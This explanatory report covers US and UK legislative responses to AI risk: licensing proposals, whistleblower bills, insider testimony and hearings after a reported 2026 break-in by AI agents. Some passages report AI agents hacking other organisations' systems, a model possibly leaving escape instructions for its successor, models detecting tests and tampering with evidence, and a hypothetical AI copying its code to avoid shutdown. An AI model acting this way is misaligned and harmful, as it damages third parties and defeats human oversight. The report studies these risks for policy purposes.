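At the July hearing, Dario Amodei asked for outside testing before release, and Stuart Russell asked for compulsory recalls. Blumenthal and Hawley published their framework in September, a few days before the third hearing. The text from Blumenthal's office combines several people's ideas. It includes the licensing Altman proposed, but it also covers "high-risk situations" such as facial recognition, which is closer to Montgomery's approach. It would give individuals the right to sue AI companies, as Hawley wanted. The oversight body's staff would face strict conflict-of-interest rules, which addresses Hawley's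 worry about regulatory capture.

The framework went further than Altman had asked for. He had told Hawaii Democrat Mazie Hirono that licences were "not for what these models are capable of today". But the framework gives GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, as an example of a model that companies would need a licence to develop.

The framework leaves out Marcus's proposal for an international agency and Russell's proposal for recalls. It keeps the phrase "safety brakes", which Blumenthal had used in July when discussing how to stop a dangerous system, but applies it to telling people when AI has made a decision about them and letting them ask for a human review. Those rights are useful to someone whose loan application a computer has rejected, but they wouldn't stop a system that was out of control.

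Blumenthal hoped to pass licensing rules by the end of 2023, according to techyes' *Sen. Blumenthal hopes to pass AI legislation by year's end*. Two years later, he and Hawley instead introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would ban the deployment of an advanced model until it meets the bill's safety criteria, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). Developers would have to submit models for tests of whether the models could be used as weapons or escape control, according to MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*. The Department of Energy would use the results to advise Congress on permanent rules.

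This bill is arguably stricter than the framework, which required a developer to maintain a testing programme to get a licence. The bill requires a model to meet set criteria before anyone can use it commercially, which is very close to what Altman had described to Kennedy.

In June 2026 two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. Samp, Tobey and colleagues (2026) explain in *US Federal* that the draft would license auditors. Large developers would have to hire one of these auditors to check their safety practices twice a year, and would have to report serious incidents to the government. They could be fined for breaking the rules but wouldn't need permission to release a model. The draft keeps the independent audits from Altman's three requests to Kennedy but drops the licence.

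| Proposal | Who needs approval | Wording or main rule |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, May 2023 | Developers of models more powerful than those of 2023 | "licensing and testing requirements" above "a threshold of capabilities" |
| Graham, May 2023 | Makers of AI tools | An agency that "issues them a license and can take it away" |
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework, September 2023 | Developers of models like GPT-4 or models for high-risk uses | Companies "should be required to register with an independent oversight body" |
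| Blumenthal–Hawley bill, September 2025 | Developers of advanced models | No deployment until the model meets safety criteria |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 | Auditors | The government licenses "independent verification organizations" |

Congress has enacted none of these. Members had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). In *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, McDaniel (2026) found members more willing to regulate but did not expect a law soon.

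Congress did act on one narrower item in the framework, a request to prohibit sexual deepfakes of real people. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 made publishing them a crime. That law was easier to agree on because it punishes individuals for an act that almost nobody defends and doesn't require a new regulator.

### Schumer's closed forums

On 13 September 2023, the day after the third hearing, Chuck Schumer opened the first of his nine AI Insight Forums. Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Bill Gates attended, along with the head of the AFL-CIO union federation, the president of a screenwriters' union, and Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley. The Daily Beast's *Congress Is Blowing It When It Comes to AI Regulation* counted 13 technology chief executives among 22 guests and called this "the vast majority", which overstates a share of 59%.

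Senators at the forum could submit written questions but couldn't question the guests directly. Massachusetts Democrat Elizabeth Warren objected that billionaires were lobbying Congress "with no questions asked". Hawley called it ridiculous to have "all these monopolists" advising senators on the rules for their own businesses. The format did let a union leader and a chief executive answer each other, which rarely happens at a hearing, but outsiders had to rely on participants' accounts of the discussion. Schumer told reporters that everyone had raised a hand when he asked whether government should have a role in regulating AI. Agreement on such a general question is weak evidence that the executives would have accepted a licence.

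Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who helped write the White House's AI Bill of Rights, told the Daily Beast that licensing suits drugs better than AI. A drug has a specific purpose that a regulator can judge, whereas people can use a general-purpose model for almost anything. This is a good reason to doubt that a licence would prevent discrimination by hiring software built on such a model, but a weaker objection to testing for a few dangerous abilities. A regulator can check whether a model helps people make biological weapons without knowing what each customer wants it for.

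In May 2024 Schumer and three other senators published a roadmap based on the forums. They called for at least $32 billion a year for AI research outside defence and asked committees to consider laws on many subjects, but didn't propose a licence.

The spending figure came from the 2021 report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. As Leach notes, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired that commission and was also a guest at the first forum. The forums may have helped keep the figure under discussion, but it was already more than two years old when they began. Without a public record, outsiders can't tell who argued for or against licensing, so licensing's absence from the roadmap isn't evidence that the executives blocked it.

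### Altman changes position

Altman next testified to Congress on 8 May 2025, before the Senate Commerce Committee. Fortune (2025) reported that the hearing was about beating China in AI and that the senators were "largely friendly and deferential". Altman warned against ill-considered rules that would slow American companies. He said that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing a model would be "disastrous" for the country's lead. Two years earlier, he had agreed with Graham that an agency should be able to put a company out of business by taking away its licence.

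Altman had already raised the worry about China in 2023. When Welch asked about the dangers of having an agency, Altman first answered that it might slow American industry and let China move faster. The balance between that risk and the others had since changed. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model that competed with leading American ones at a lower cost. Republicans had also won control of the Senate and the White House, and they were much less interested in new regulation.

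Altman kept his new position after the politics began to shift again. In June 2026 he advised Congress to fund AI testing but not to require approval for models, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath*.

### The attempt to bar state AI laws

While Congress failed to pass a national law, states began passing their own. On 21 May 2025 a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee held a hearing on these laws and the EU's AI Act. Sean Heather of the US Chamber of Commerce, the venture capitalist Marc Bhargava and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute spoke against heavy regulation. The fourth witness, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, defended the states.

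Thierer argued that the European Union and California were both putting pressure on American developers. He wanted a moratorium on state rules, which he called a "learning period". The hearing memo included a question about how far a "patchwork" of state laws was "undermining American competitiveness", wording that made it harder for a witness to reply that it wasn't.

Committee Republicans had attached a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation to the House budget bill before the hearing, as the R Street Institute reported at the time. The House passed the bill the day after the hearing. The testimony therefore could not have prompted the moratorium, though it could help members defend it.

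Thierer has a better claim to earlier influence. The R Street Institute's account of his work that spring shows that on 8 April, before the moratorium entered the budget bill, he asked another House committee to override or pause state rules. However, business groups had long wanted the same thing.

The argument against a patchwork of state laws supports more than one policy. Complying with different laws in every state is expensive, especially for a small company, but a single strict national law would solve that problem too. In 2023, Marcus cited the cost of meeting different rules in Missouri and California as a reason for international coordination. A moratorium would have given companies uniformity by leaving many of the subjects that states regulate without any specific rules.

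On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to one to remove the moratorium. Marsha Blackburn proposed the amendment. She had pressed Altman in 2023 about songwriters in Tennessee, which now protects performers' voices from AI imitation. Three of the four witnesses at the House hearing were aligned with industry, but senators rejected their proposal after thinking about laws their own states wanted to keep.

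Republicans tried again that November, Quinlan reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). They considered adding a bar on such enforcement to the annual defence bill but left it out. In December President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration still has to persuade judges or Congress. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, has contested each federal move since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

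The Obernolte–Trahan draft proposes a narrower bar on state laws. It would last three years and cover only laws that regulate how companies develop models before release. States could still regulate chatbots that the public uses. But Samp and colleagues think the draft could override laws in California, New York and Illinois on the most advanced models, even though it borrows heavily from those laws.

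The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). As of December 2026, Congress has not passed a general ban on state AI laws.

### Who can make a chief executive testify?

After AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems in the summer of 2026, House Democrats wanted the companies' leaders to explain themselves in public. On 10 August Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, sent a letter from his colleagues to Speaker Mike Johnson. They asked that the heads of the largest AI companies "answer questions under oath" about what had caused the incidents, whether the companies had been negligent and what rules would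 prevent a repeat. They also asked for independent experts.

The Democrats had to ask because, as Stanciuc explains, members of the minority can't call a hearing or issue a subpoena. Those powers belonged to Johnson and the Republican committee chairs. Johnson had met Altman in June, called the meeting "very good" and productive, and spoken of a light-touch framework.

Casar and his colleagues also wrote to the companies, asking for replies by 24 August, though a company can ignore such a letter at little legal risk. Among other things, they asked whether a model had left instructions to help its successor escape its constraints.

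Even Hawley, whose subcommittee could have sought a subpoena, held the "Rogue AI" hearing in September without Altman. When Democrats take over both chambers in January 2027, their committee chairs will control the hearings that Casar had to request. Putting executives under oath would help the chairs most in establishing facts, such as when a company learned of a break-in. It would be less useful for testing predictions about future AI, because an executive whose prediction turns out to be wrong hasn't necessarily lied.

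### Why executives ask for regulation

By September 2026 Altman and Amodei were both saying that AI development should slow down. Prior (2026) reported in *Republican Lawmakers Question Big Tech's AI Doomsday Warnings As Regulation Debate Erupts* that some Republicans distrusted them. Troy Downing of Montana pointed out that executives who feared their own technology could stop building it, "so there's something else going on there". Brad Knott of North Carolina suspected big businesses of using government "to suppress competition". Obernolte disagreed. He called the recent incidents "warning shots" and wanted Congress to act before an AI disaster on the scale of Chernobyl.

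Downing's argument is weaker than it sounds. An executive may believe that everyone should slow down, and that stopping alone would only hand the lead to a less careful rival. Asking the government to bind all companies is a sensible response to that problem. But that reasoning doesn't explain why an executive would oppose requiring approval for every company's most powerful models, as Altman did in June.

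There is some evidence that Altman's concern is sincere. The warning about superhuman machine intelligence that Blumenthal read to him dates from early 2015, before OpenAI existed or had a market to protect. Marcus, a frequent critic of the company, told senators that Altman's sincerity was obvious to someone sitting beside him. Marcus's impression is much weaker evidence, since a person can fear a technology and still shape the rules to suit a company.

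Knott's suspicion fits licensing quite well, because a large company can spread the cost of lawyers and tests over far more customers than a small one. Altman did ask Congress to spare smaller companies, but the exemption would protect only a start-up with a weak model, not one about to catch up with OpenAI, so it doesn't rule out a competitive motive. The change of position in 2025 is harder to explain this way, unless OpenAI had come to see Chinese developers as the more serious threat, since an American licence might not restrain them.

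A company might also support a mild rule, or one that won't affect it soon, to avoid a strict one. In 2023, when a new law seemed possible, Altman proposed licences for models that didn't exist yet. By 2025 there was much less pressure for a law, and he had largely dropped his support for licences. This explanation fits the timing best, but Altman may have come to think that licences were the wrong way to deal with a danger he still took seriously.

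Montgomery's testimony shows that the companies don't share one strategy. IBM opposed a new agency from the start, and the use-based rules it preferred would have put many of the duties on its own customers.

The three explanations predict different behaviour once a bill has a specific text. A company that is mainly worried about safety should accept requirements that cost it more than they cost its rivals. If it wants protection from competitors, it should resist exemptions for firms close to catching up. If it is trying to prevent stricter regulation, its support should fade whenever that regulation becomes less likely. Researchers could test this by comparing executives' testimony with the amendments their lobbyists request, across several companies and years.

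The new Congress may provide such a test. If executives start to favour prior approval again in 2027, just as a strict law becomes more likely, the timing will look suspicious, although the break-ins of 2026 also gave sincere people a reason to change their minds. An internal document, such as a company's 2023 analysis of how licences would affect its rivals, would be better evidence of its motives than another sworn statement of concern. From January, Democratic chairs will be able to seek such documents by subpoena.

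## Testimony by former employees of AI companies

In 2023 Sam Altman told senators that OpenAI tested its systems extensively before releasing them. The next year Josh Hawley read part of that testimony to Helen Toner, who had since left OpenAI's board, and asked whether it was accurate. Toner said someone could accurately describe the company's work that way, but she wanted to know how much testing was enough, and whether the safety team joined a project at the start or first saw the product a couple of weeks before launch. She added that she was drawing on what she had heard across the industry, not on any specific incident at OpenAI.

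Insider witnesses are current or former employees of AI companies who testify from inside knowledge, not on the company's behalf. Committees call them to learn things like whether staff follow the company's safety policy. Executives know this, but they have reasons to keep quiet if the answer is no, and academics seldom get close enough to find out. Toner was a director rather than an employee, but senators questioned her for the same reason.

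Former employees have their own weaknesses as witnesses. Each saw only part of a large company and has no inside knowledge of the systems it has built since they left. Confidentiality agreements restrict what they can say. Some have a grievance against the company, or a job that now depends on the warnings they give.

### The insiders' hearing of September 2024

Toner's exchange with Hawley took place on 17 September 2024, at the last of the Senate's six "Oversight of AI" hearings. *Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hosts Hearing on Oversight of AI* (Hendrix, 2024) includes the transcript. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, oversimplified when he told the four witnesses that they had all left companies over safety concerns. Google had fired Margaret Mitchell in 2021, and Toner left OpenAI's board as part of the deal that brought Altman back. The official record, the Senate Judiciary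 Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024), lists Mitchell only as a former Google scientist, although she was then working at Hugging Face.

William Saunders researched how to control AI systems at OpenAI for three years before resigning in February 2024. He testified that for long periods, security weaknesses would have let him or hundreds of colleagues steal the company's most advanced models, including GPT-4. An outsider could hardly have known this, and a committee with subpoena power could have checked it against company records. But Saunders could speak only about the period before he left, and he acknowledged that OpenAI would say it was improving.

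He also said that OpenAI would tell customers when a product would ship, and that the safety team then had to fit its work into the time left.

Toner said less about what she had seen herself. She had written that her time on the board taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line". When Blumenthal asked for examples, she gave two that journalists had already reported. In one, Microsoft released GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. Hawley then asked about her earlier claim that Altman had misinformed the board about safety processes, and she answered only as far as her confidentiality obligations allowed. The senators learned few new facts from her, but her answers usefully indicated which press reports a former director considers fair.

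David Evan Harris, who worked on two safety teams at Meta between 2018 and 2023, told senators that neither team still existed. He recounted an industry joke in which regulators are a bear chasing technology companies. The bear eats the slowest runner, so a company needs only to point to a rival that does less about safety. Harris concluded that voluntary promises don't work and that laws need "shalls rather than mays". He wanted companies to be liable for their products and to mark AI-generated content with hard-to-remove embedded data about its origin.

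Mitchell said that safety staff tend to have little power because companies promote people for launching products, while someone who prevents a harm can't prove that it would have happened. She and her colleagues had designed "model cards", which describe a model's intended uses and how well it works for different groups of people, partly so that ethics staff would have something to launch. She asked Congress to fund research on how training data affects a model's output, and to require companies to document and disclose more about their systems.

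One exchange showed that even a current employee may not know what her company hosts. Harris said that Hugging Face still hosted copies of an image generator whose training data included images of child sexual abuse. Mitchell, the company's chief ethics scientist, replied that she hadn't been aware of this and wanted to follow it up.

### Different fears, similar laws

Toner told senators that many people inside the leading companies expected AI as capable as a human within 10 or 20 years, and some expected it within one to three. Many of them also thought it could lead to human extinction. She didn't claim to know who was right. When Hawley asked whether OpenAI was doing enough, she said she had serious concerns if the company's most aggressive forecasts were correct, and fewer if they were wrong.

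Saunders said there was at least a 10% chance of something "catastrophically dangerous" within about three years. To show how fast AI was improving, he pointed to a model that OpenAI had announced days earlier, which had beaten his own result in an international computing competition. He had left the company seven months before the announcement, so he probably knew little more about that model than the public did.

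Mitchell doubted that "human-level" intelligence was a useful idea and preferred systems built for specific tasks, which researchers can test more rigorously. Harris worked on bias, election deepfakes and harm to children, but at conferences full of computer scientists trying to stop AI from wiping out humanity, he found "almost no disagreement" with them about policy. Both he and they wanted liability, licensing, registration and labels on AI-generated content.

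Harris's point is a good reply to the claim that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms, but some of the agreement is only on broad types of policy. A licensing agency has to decide what to test for, and a test for racial bias won't reveal whether a model can help make a weapon. Labels would help voters recognise a deepfake but wouldn't restrain a system that had escaped control. The senators asked about both kinds of danger. Amy Klobuchar concentrated on election deepfakes and Marsha Blackburn on privacy and musicians' voices, while Blumenthal asked about child abuse images as well as catastrophic risks.

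Toner's own list suited either concern. She asked for six things:

- transparency rules for developers of high-stakes systems
- research on measuring AI and making it safe
- independent audits
- protection for whistleblowers
- more technical expertise in government
- clearer rules on who is liable for harm

### From silenced employees to whistleblower bills

Saunders and Mitchell also asked for whistleblower protection. Saunders said that OpenAI had given every departing employee an agreement not to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed, and that anyone who refused to sign would lose their shares. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million when he refused to sign in 2024. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

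Existing law offered potential whistleblowers little help. Toner pointed out that whistleblower protections in private industry mostly cover reports of lawbreaking, but many worrying practices at AI companies are legal. Blumenthal called this "a very important point" and restated it in his own words, a first step toward taking up a witness's idea. Mitchell said that potential whistleblowers also didn't know whom to call and faced a rich company's lawyers alone.

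On 15 May 2025, Iowa Republican Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. The bill would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. The protection would cover current and former employees and independent contractors who act in good faith, according to Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*. Legisletter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that workers who faced retaliation from their employer could get their jobs back and receive double their lost pay.

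The bill meets Saunders's request for protection that doesn't depend on a law being broken. It does less to meet his request for a contact point in government with the right expertise, since the channels Legisletter describes are Congress, the Justice Department and the worker's own boss.

The insiders' testimony plausibly helped bring about the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). Three of its five original co-sponsors, Hawley, Klobuchar and Blackburn, had questioned the witnesses eight months earlier. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Grassley said the bill was needed because restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements discourage people from speaking up, which closely matches what Saunders described.

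But the complaint was public before the hearing. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter about such agreements. Grassley, who had promoted whistleblower laws for decades, was already pressing OpenAI on the subject that summer. The hearing probably did more to recruit co-sponsors than to supply the idea for the bill.

The bill went to the Senate's health, education and labour committee, and Legisletter recorded no further action by June 2026. That month Grassley and Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress normally passes. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's draft Great American AI Act also has whistleblower clauses. None of these proposals had become law by late August, when Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to strengthen them.

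Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) warn in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that Grassley's bill could still leave unprotected the evaluators whom companies contract to test their models, and employees who report violations of state AI laws. The gap for evaluators matters because they often see newer systems than former employees do.

### Kokotajlo's forecast and two requests

Hawley held his "Rogue AI" hearing on 30 September 2026, after OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. Kokotajlo was the only former employee of a frontier AI company on the panel.

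Kokotajlo had left OpenAI more than two years before he testified to the Senate, partly because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly and partly to speak more freely. His job there had included forecasting. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, the spoken testimony he published afterwards, Kokotajlo (2026) said that Anthropic and OpenAI planned to reach superintelligence, meaning AI better than the best humans at everything, by automating AI research. He said that AI already wrote almost all the code at such companies and that the next step was for it to run the whole research process. He guessed that there was about a 50% chance of this by the end of 2028.

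Kokotajlo compared the people at such a company to a board of directors whose employees are all AIs. The people would depend on the AIs to explain what was happening. He expected hidden misbehaviour to get harder to notice because models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, their written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what they are doing, and they are getting good enough at hacking to tamper with the evidence.

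Kokotajlo no longer worked in a lab, so he quoted a published statement by Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote that he barely looked at raw code any more and struggled to engage deeply with the model's explanations. Selsam's account is better evidence of current practice than Kokotajlo's memory of 2024, though it describes only one researcher. The 50% figure is a personal judgement. Marius Hobbhahn gave a similar forecast at the hearing, saying that within two years labs could have fully automated AI researchers. But he and Kokotajlo follow the same research and worry about the same outcome, so their estimates aren't fully independent.

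Kokotajlo's first request was for much more transparency. He said there had been several incidents in which groups of agents went rogue, but that METR, the testing organisation, was allowed to investigate only one and got six days on OpenAI's premises. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Kokotajlo wanted companies to give third parties their incident logs, the amount of computing power they devote to keeping AI under control, and information that would help outsiders predict new capabilities.

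His second request was more radical. He cited recent estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each spend around half of their computing power on AI research and development, and suggested cutting that share to, for example, 10%. The companies could use the rest to serve customers, lower prices and do safety research, while their race to automate AI research slowed.

A limit on the share of computing power used for research would become less restrictive if the companies kept growing. A company that uses 50 of its 100 units for research could use only 10 under a 10% limit, but once it had expanded to 500 units, it could use 50 again. Regulators would also have to separate safety research from other AI research, although the same experiment can serve both. They could not enforce the limit without the disclosures in his first request, so transparency is the more practical place to start.

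### What the other witnesses wanted

Krishnan (2026) reported in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that Chris Painter of METR asked for more public disclosure of incidents and of what frontier models can do. METR is an outside body, but it had been inside OpenAI more recently than Kokotajlo had. Its weakness is that it needs the company's permission to look.

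Hobbhahn's proposal would reduce that dependence. He wanted Congress to require "embedded evaluations", in which qualified independent researchers test models throughout development with the same access as employees. These researchers would have the current knowledge that former employees lose, and their promotions would not depend on the company. Hobbhahn's organisation does this kind of work and could benefit from such a law.

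Law professor Paul Ohm suggested amending the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, so that people could sue AI developers and deployers for losses when an agent carries out a cyberattack. He wanted strict liability for serious physical injury or death.

### How senators responded

Hawley told the hearing that he wasn't sure AI would drive humanity extinct but was deeply concerned about cyberattacks by AI agents. He summed up his remedy as "if you break it, you pay for it". He also rejected requests from AI companies for an exemption from antitrust law, which limits agreements between competitors, saying the companies wanted to write the regulations themselves.

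Kokotajlo noted that Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk had all agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" but hadn't meaningfully done so. If companies can't safely agree among themselves to slow down, the government would have to impose limits. Kokotajlo asked for such limits, so Hawley's objection to collusion doesn't apply to his proposal.

Most of the other Republicans worried about China. According to Liu, Joni Ernst of Iowa said, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause". Michigan Democrat Gary Peters also feared that a pause would put the United States at a disadvantage, while Ruben Gallego doubted that China's government, which restricts the internet so heavily, would let rogue agents operate freely. Kokotajlo argued that slowing American companies would slow Chinese progress too.

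Senators agreed more about disclosure. New Jersey's Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, was concerned that many incidents never become public. Roll Call reported that Florida Republican Ashley Moody asked about incident reporting and transparency.

On 1 October Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported that Hawley and Connecticut Democrat Chris Murphy had introduced their liability bill. The AI Agent Accountability Act would amend the hacking law that Ohm had discussed. A Taiwanese news report, 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, lists three main provisions:

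- People who operate an agent would face criminal and civil liability if they knew it would recklessly cause hacking damage.
- Developers would face both kinds of liability if they lacked reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that their agent could hack.
- The US attorney general and state attorneys general could prosecute them.

Krishnan described Hawley as pushing for "strict developer liability", but the bill's developer provision isn't strict liability in the legal sense. A developer with reasonable safeguards would have a defence, whereas Ohm's proposal would remove that defence in cases of injury and death. The provision seems to reach further than the "reckless design" Hawley had announced two days earlier, because it covers developers who merely should have known. Ohm may have encouraged that, but the bill appeared the day after the hearing, so it was probably already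 written.

None of these provisions limits computing power or requires transparency. Hawley took up a harm that Kokotajlo had described but chose a different remedy, closer to what the White House would accept. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reported that the Trump administration also preferred lawsuits to new rules, while experts doubted that current law covered rogue agents. Lawsuits may come too late to address Kokotajlo's concern, since he fears that nobody will notice the most serious failures in time.

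### Did the break-in or the testimony move Congress?

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 10 August | House Democrats ask for sworn testimony from AI executives |
| 10 September | Hawley's investigation of OpenAI becomes public |
| 15 September | Hawley and Blumenthal press for a vote on their testing bill |
| 16 September | Scheduled date of Bernie Sanders's private briefing |
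| 29 September | Hawley announces a liability bill |
| 30 September | "Rogue AI" hearing |
| 1 October | News of the Hawley–Murphy bill's introduction |
| 5 October | New York City Council hearing |
| 7 October | Democrats release two further proposals |

Legislators were acting well before the witnesses spoke. Hawley had sent OpenAI 16 questions about the break-in, with answers due on 1 October (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*). Senators from both parties sent the company separate queries (ABC News, 2026, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*). The push for a vote on a bill that Hawley and Blumenthal had introduced the previous year also came two weeks before the hearing (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

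The House had also been working on disclosure. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) described a measure that would require transparency, incident reports and outside audits from developers of advanced AI. Kokotajlo and Painter therefore supported an idea that legislators were already considering. By mid-September, none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor.

On 7 October Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a framework on "catastrophic" risks (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). Both came a week after the hearing, which left very little time to draft a new proposal in response to the testimony, and the break-in had given Democrats the same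 reason to act since July.

At the 2024 hearing, Saunders warned senators that AI systems might carry out cyberattacks on their own. Congress passed no law to prevent that, whereas the break-in two years later led to investigations and bills within weeks. The break-in doesn't explain all of the difference, because by 2026 AI had also become much more capable and an election was near. But it seems to have had more influence than anything a witness told Congress in September 2024.

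Testimony may still have affected how senators understood the break-in. Without earlier warnings about loss of control, they might have treated it as an ordinary security failure. The insiders' hearing had also given Hawley and Blumenthal another chance to defend their framework, which helped them have a bill ready when the break-in happened.

### The companies testify in New York

On 5 October 2026 the New York City Council questioned AI companies alongside their critics, which Hawley's subcommittee hadn't managed to do. *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that all 51 members could take part and that the council was considering ten bills on AI in the city. Policy staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta appeared. SpaceXAI stayed away despite a subpoena, and the council's speaker, Julie Menin, planned to go to court over its absence.

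Three former researchers also testified. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, came voluntarily. Kokotajlo and former Google DeepMind researcher Alex Turner appeared remotely under subpoena. A subpoena can help a willing witness, because confidentiality agreements commonly allow disclosures that the law requires.

Coxon had left Anthropic only the month before, so his knowledge was much more recent than Kokotajlo's. He said that staff at the labs no longer checked AI-written code very carefully, which supports Selsam's account. Turner said he had sent Google's AI chief, Demis Hassabis, 25 pages of proposed contract terms and oversight measures to try to stop a deal with the Pentagon, and that Google signed the deal while senior policy staff were still reviewing the proposals. The council could ask Google about this directly because its representatives were at the same hearing.

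The witnesses' forecasts are harder to check. Coxon thought it more likely than not that humanity would lose control of AI, and Turner put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly one in three. The company representatives couldn't give a probability for the worst case, but nobody has a reliable way to calculate one. Working at a lab lets a witness report how managers responded to a warning, but it helps much less in predicting whether humanity will survive.

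### Public hearings and private briefings

Sanders scheduled a private briefing for 16 September. Stan reported that Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra were to address senators of both parties for an hour. Tegmark co-founded the Future of Life Institute, and Cotra was an independent researcher who had investigated the Hugging Face break-in. No one from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak.

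Privacy has advantages. A senator can admit to not understanding something without being on television, and an hour with three experts leaves more time for explanation than five-minute rounds of questions. Some information also shouldn't be public. Because criminals might have been watching the 2024 hearing, Mitchell declined to explain how to search training data for abusive images and offered to tell Blumenthal privately. Toner might also have said more in private, although a confidentiality agreement can apply there too.

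But claims made to legislators in private are hard to test. Blumenthal recalled in 2024 that Altman had once assured him in his office that safeguards would prevent AI's dangers. The public learned of that assurance only because Blumenthal mentioned it, and by then OpenAI's former staff were telling the committee that safety work came second to release dates. Senators at Sanders's briefing would also have had trouble testing what they heard, since all three speakers were known for taking AI's dangers seriously and no company was there to answer them.

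Private briefings probably suit a witness who wants to explain a technical problem or persuade a few undecided senators. A former employee who wants a company to change its behaviour has more to gain from a public hearing, where journalists can report the accusation and other employees can confirm or dispute it. Whistleblower protection would help in both settings, because insiders could speak without having to weigh the financial loss.

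## From evidence to recommendations in four UK reports

British select committees footnote their reports. A reference such as "Q28" points to the 28th question of an inquiry and the witness's answer, and a code such as "RAI0049" points to a written submission. Readers can therefore follow a claim from a hearing to a recommendation, which is much harder in Washington. The footnotes are still an imperfect record of influence, because staff may write a sentence first and find a witness to support it afterwards, and advisers who suggest a chapter aren't credited in footnotes.

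Four committees have published major reports on AI since 2023, two under Rishi Sunak's government and two under Andy Burnham's. They disagreed about catastrophic risk. A Lords committee said fears of human extinction were exaggerated, while a committee of MPs and peers later wanted to ban AI that could escape human control.

### From "it could kill everyone" to "some people"

The Commons science committee held its first AI hearing on 25 January 2023, eight weeks after the release of ChatGPT. It questioned Michael Osborne, a professor of machine learning at Oxford, and Michael Cohen, a doctoral student there. According to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's transcript, Osborne began with present problems, describing an Amazon hiring algorithm that preferred men to women with otherwise identical CVs. He said unbiased data wouldn't be enough to prevent such failures, because AI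 pursues "the goals that we say, not the goals that we want". He gave the example of a dog in Paris that received a steak for rescuing a child from the Seine in 1908 and then began pushing children into the river.

Conservative MP Tracey Crouch asked Cohen about the risks to people who encounter AI in everyday life. Cohen answered that superhuman AI posed a different class of risk, "which is that it could kill everyone". He compared the way developers train AI with feedback to training a dog with treats. A trainer can control a dog this way as long as the dog can't get into the treat cupboard, but a bear would probably take the treats by force. Cohen argued that a system much smarter than people would take control of its own feedback, then use all the energy it could get to protect that control, leaving none for humans.

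He thought regulation could prevent this. It would target only "long-term-planning artificial agents using a learned model of the world" and leave most economically valuable AI alone. Osborne agreed with everything Cohen had said and took some hope from the world's record of controlling nuclear weapons.

The MPs were less convinced. Stephen Metcalfe asked whether people could simply switch the system off. Cohen replied that a system much smarter than people would avoid alarming them while they could still do so, and might first copy its code to a machine nobody knew about. Metcalfe called the scenario unrealistic and asked to avoid "that rabbit hole". Aaron Bell compared the worry to fears that the particle accelerator at CERN would end the universe.

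The committee's interim report in August 2023 set out twelve challenges for AI governance, starting with bias and privacy and ending with the "existential" challenge. The committee attributed the view that AI threatens human life to "some people", and said that if they might be right, governance had to protect national security. Cohen's warning had reached a committee report, the second rung of the ladder of uptake, but the committee did not endorse it or include his remedy. Its reference to national security also suggests a concern with hostile states and terrorists, whereas Cohen feared what an AI system would do in pursuit of its own reward.

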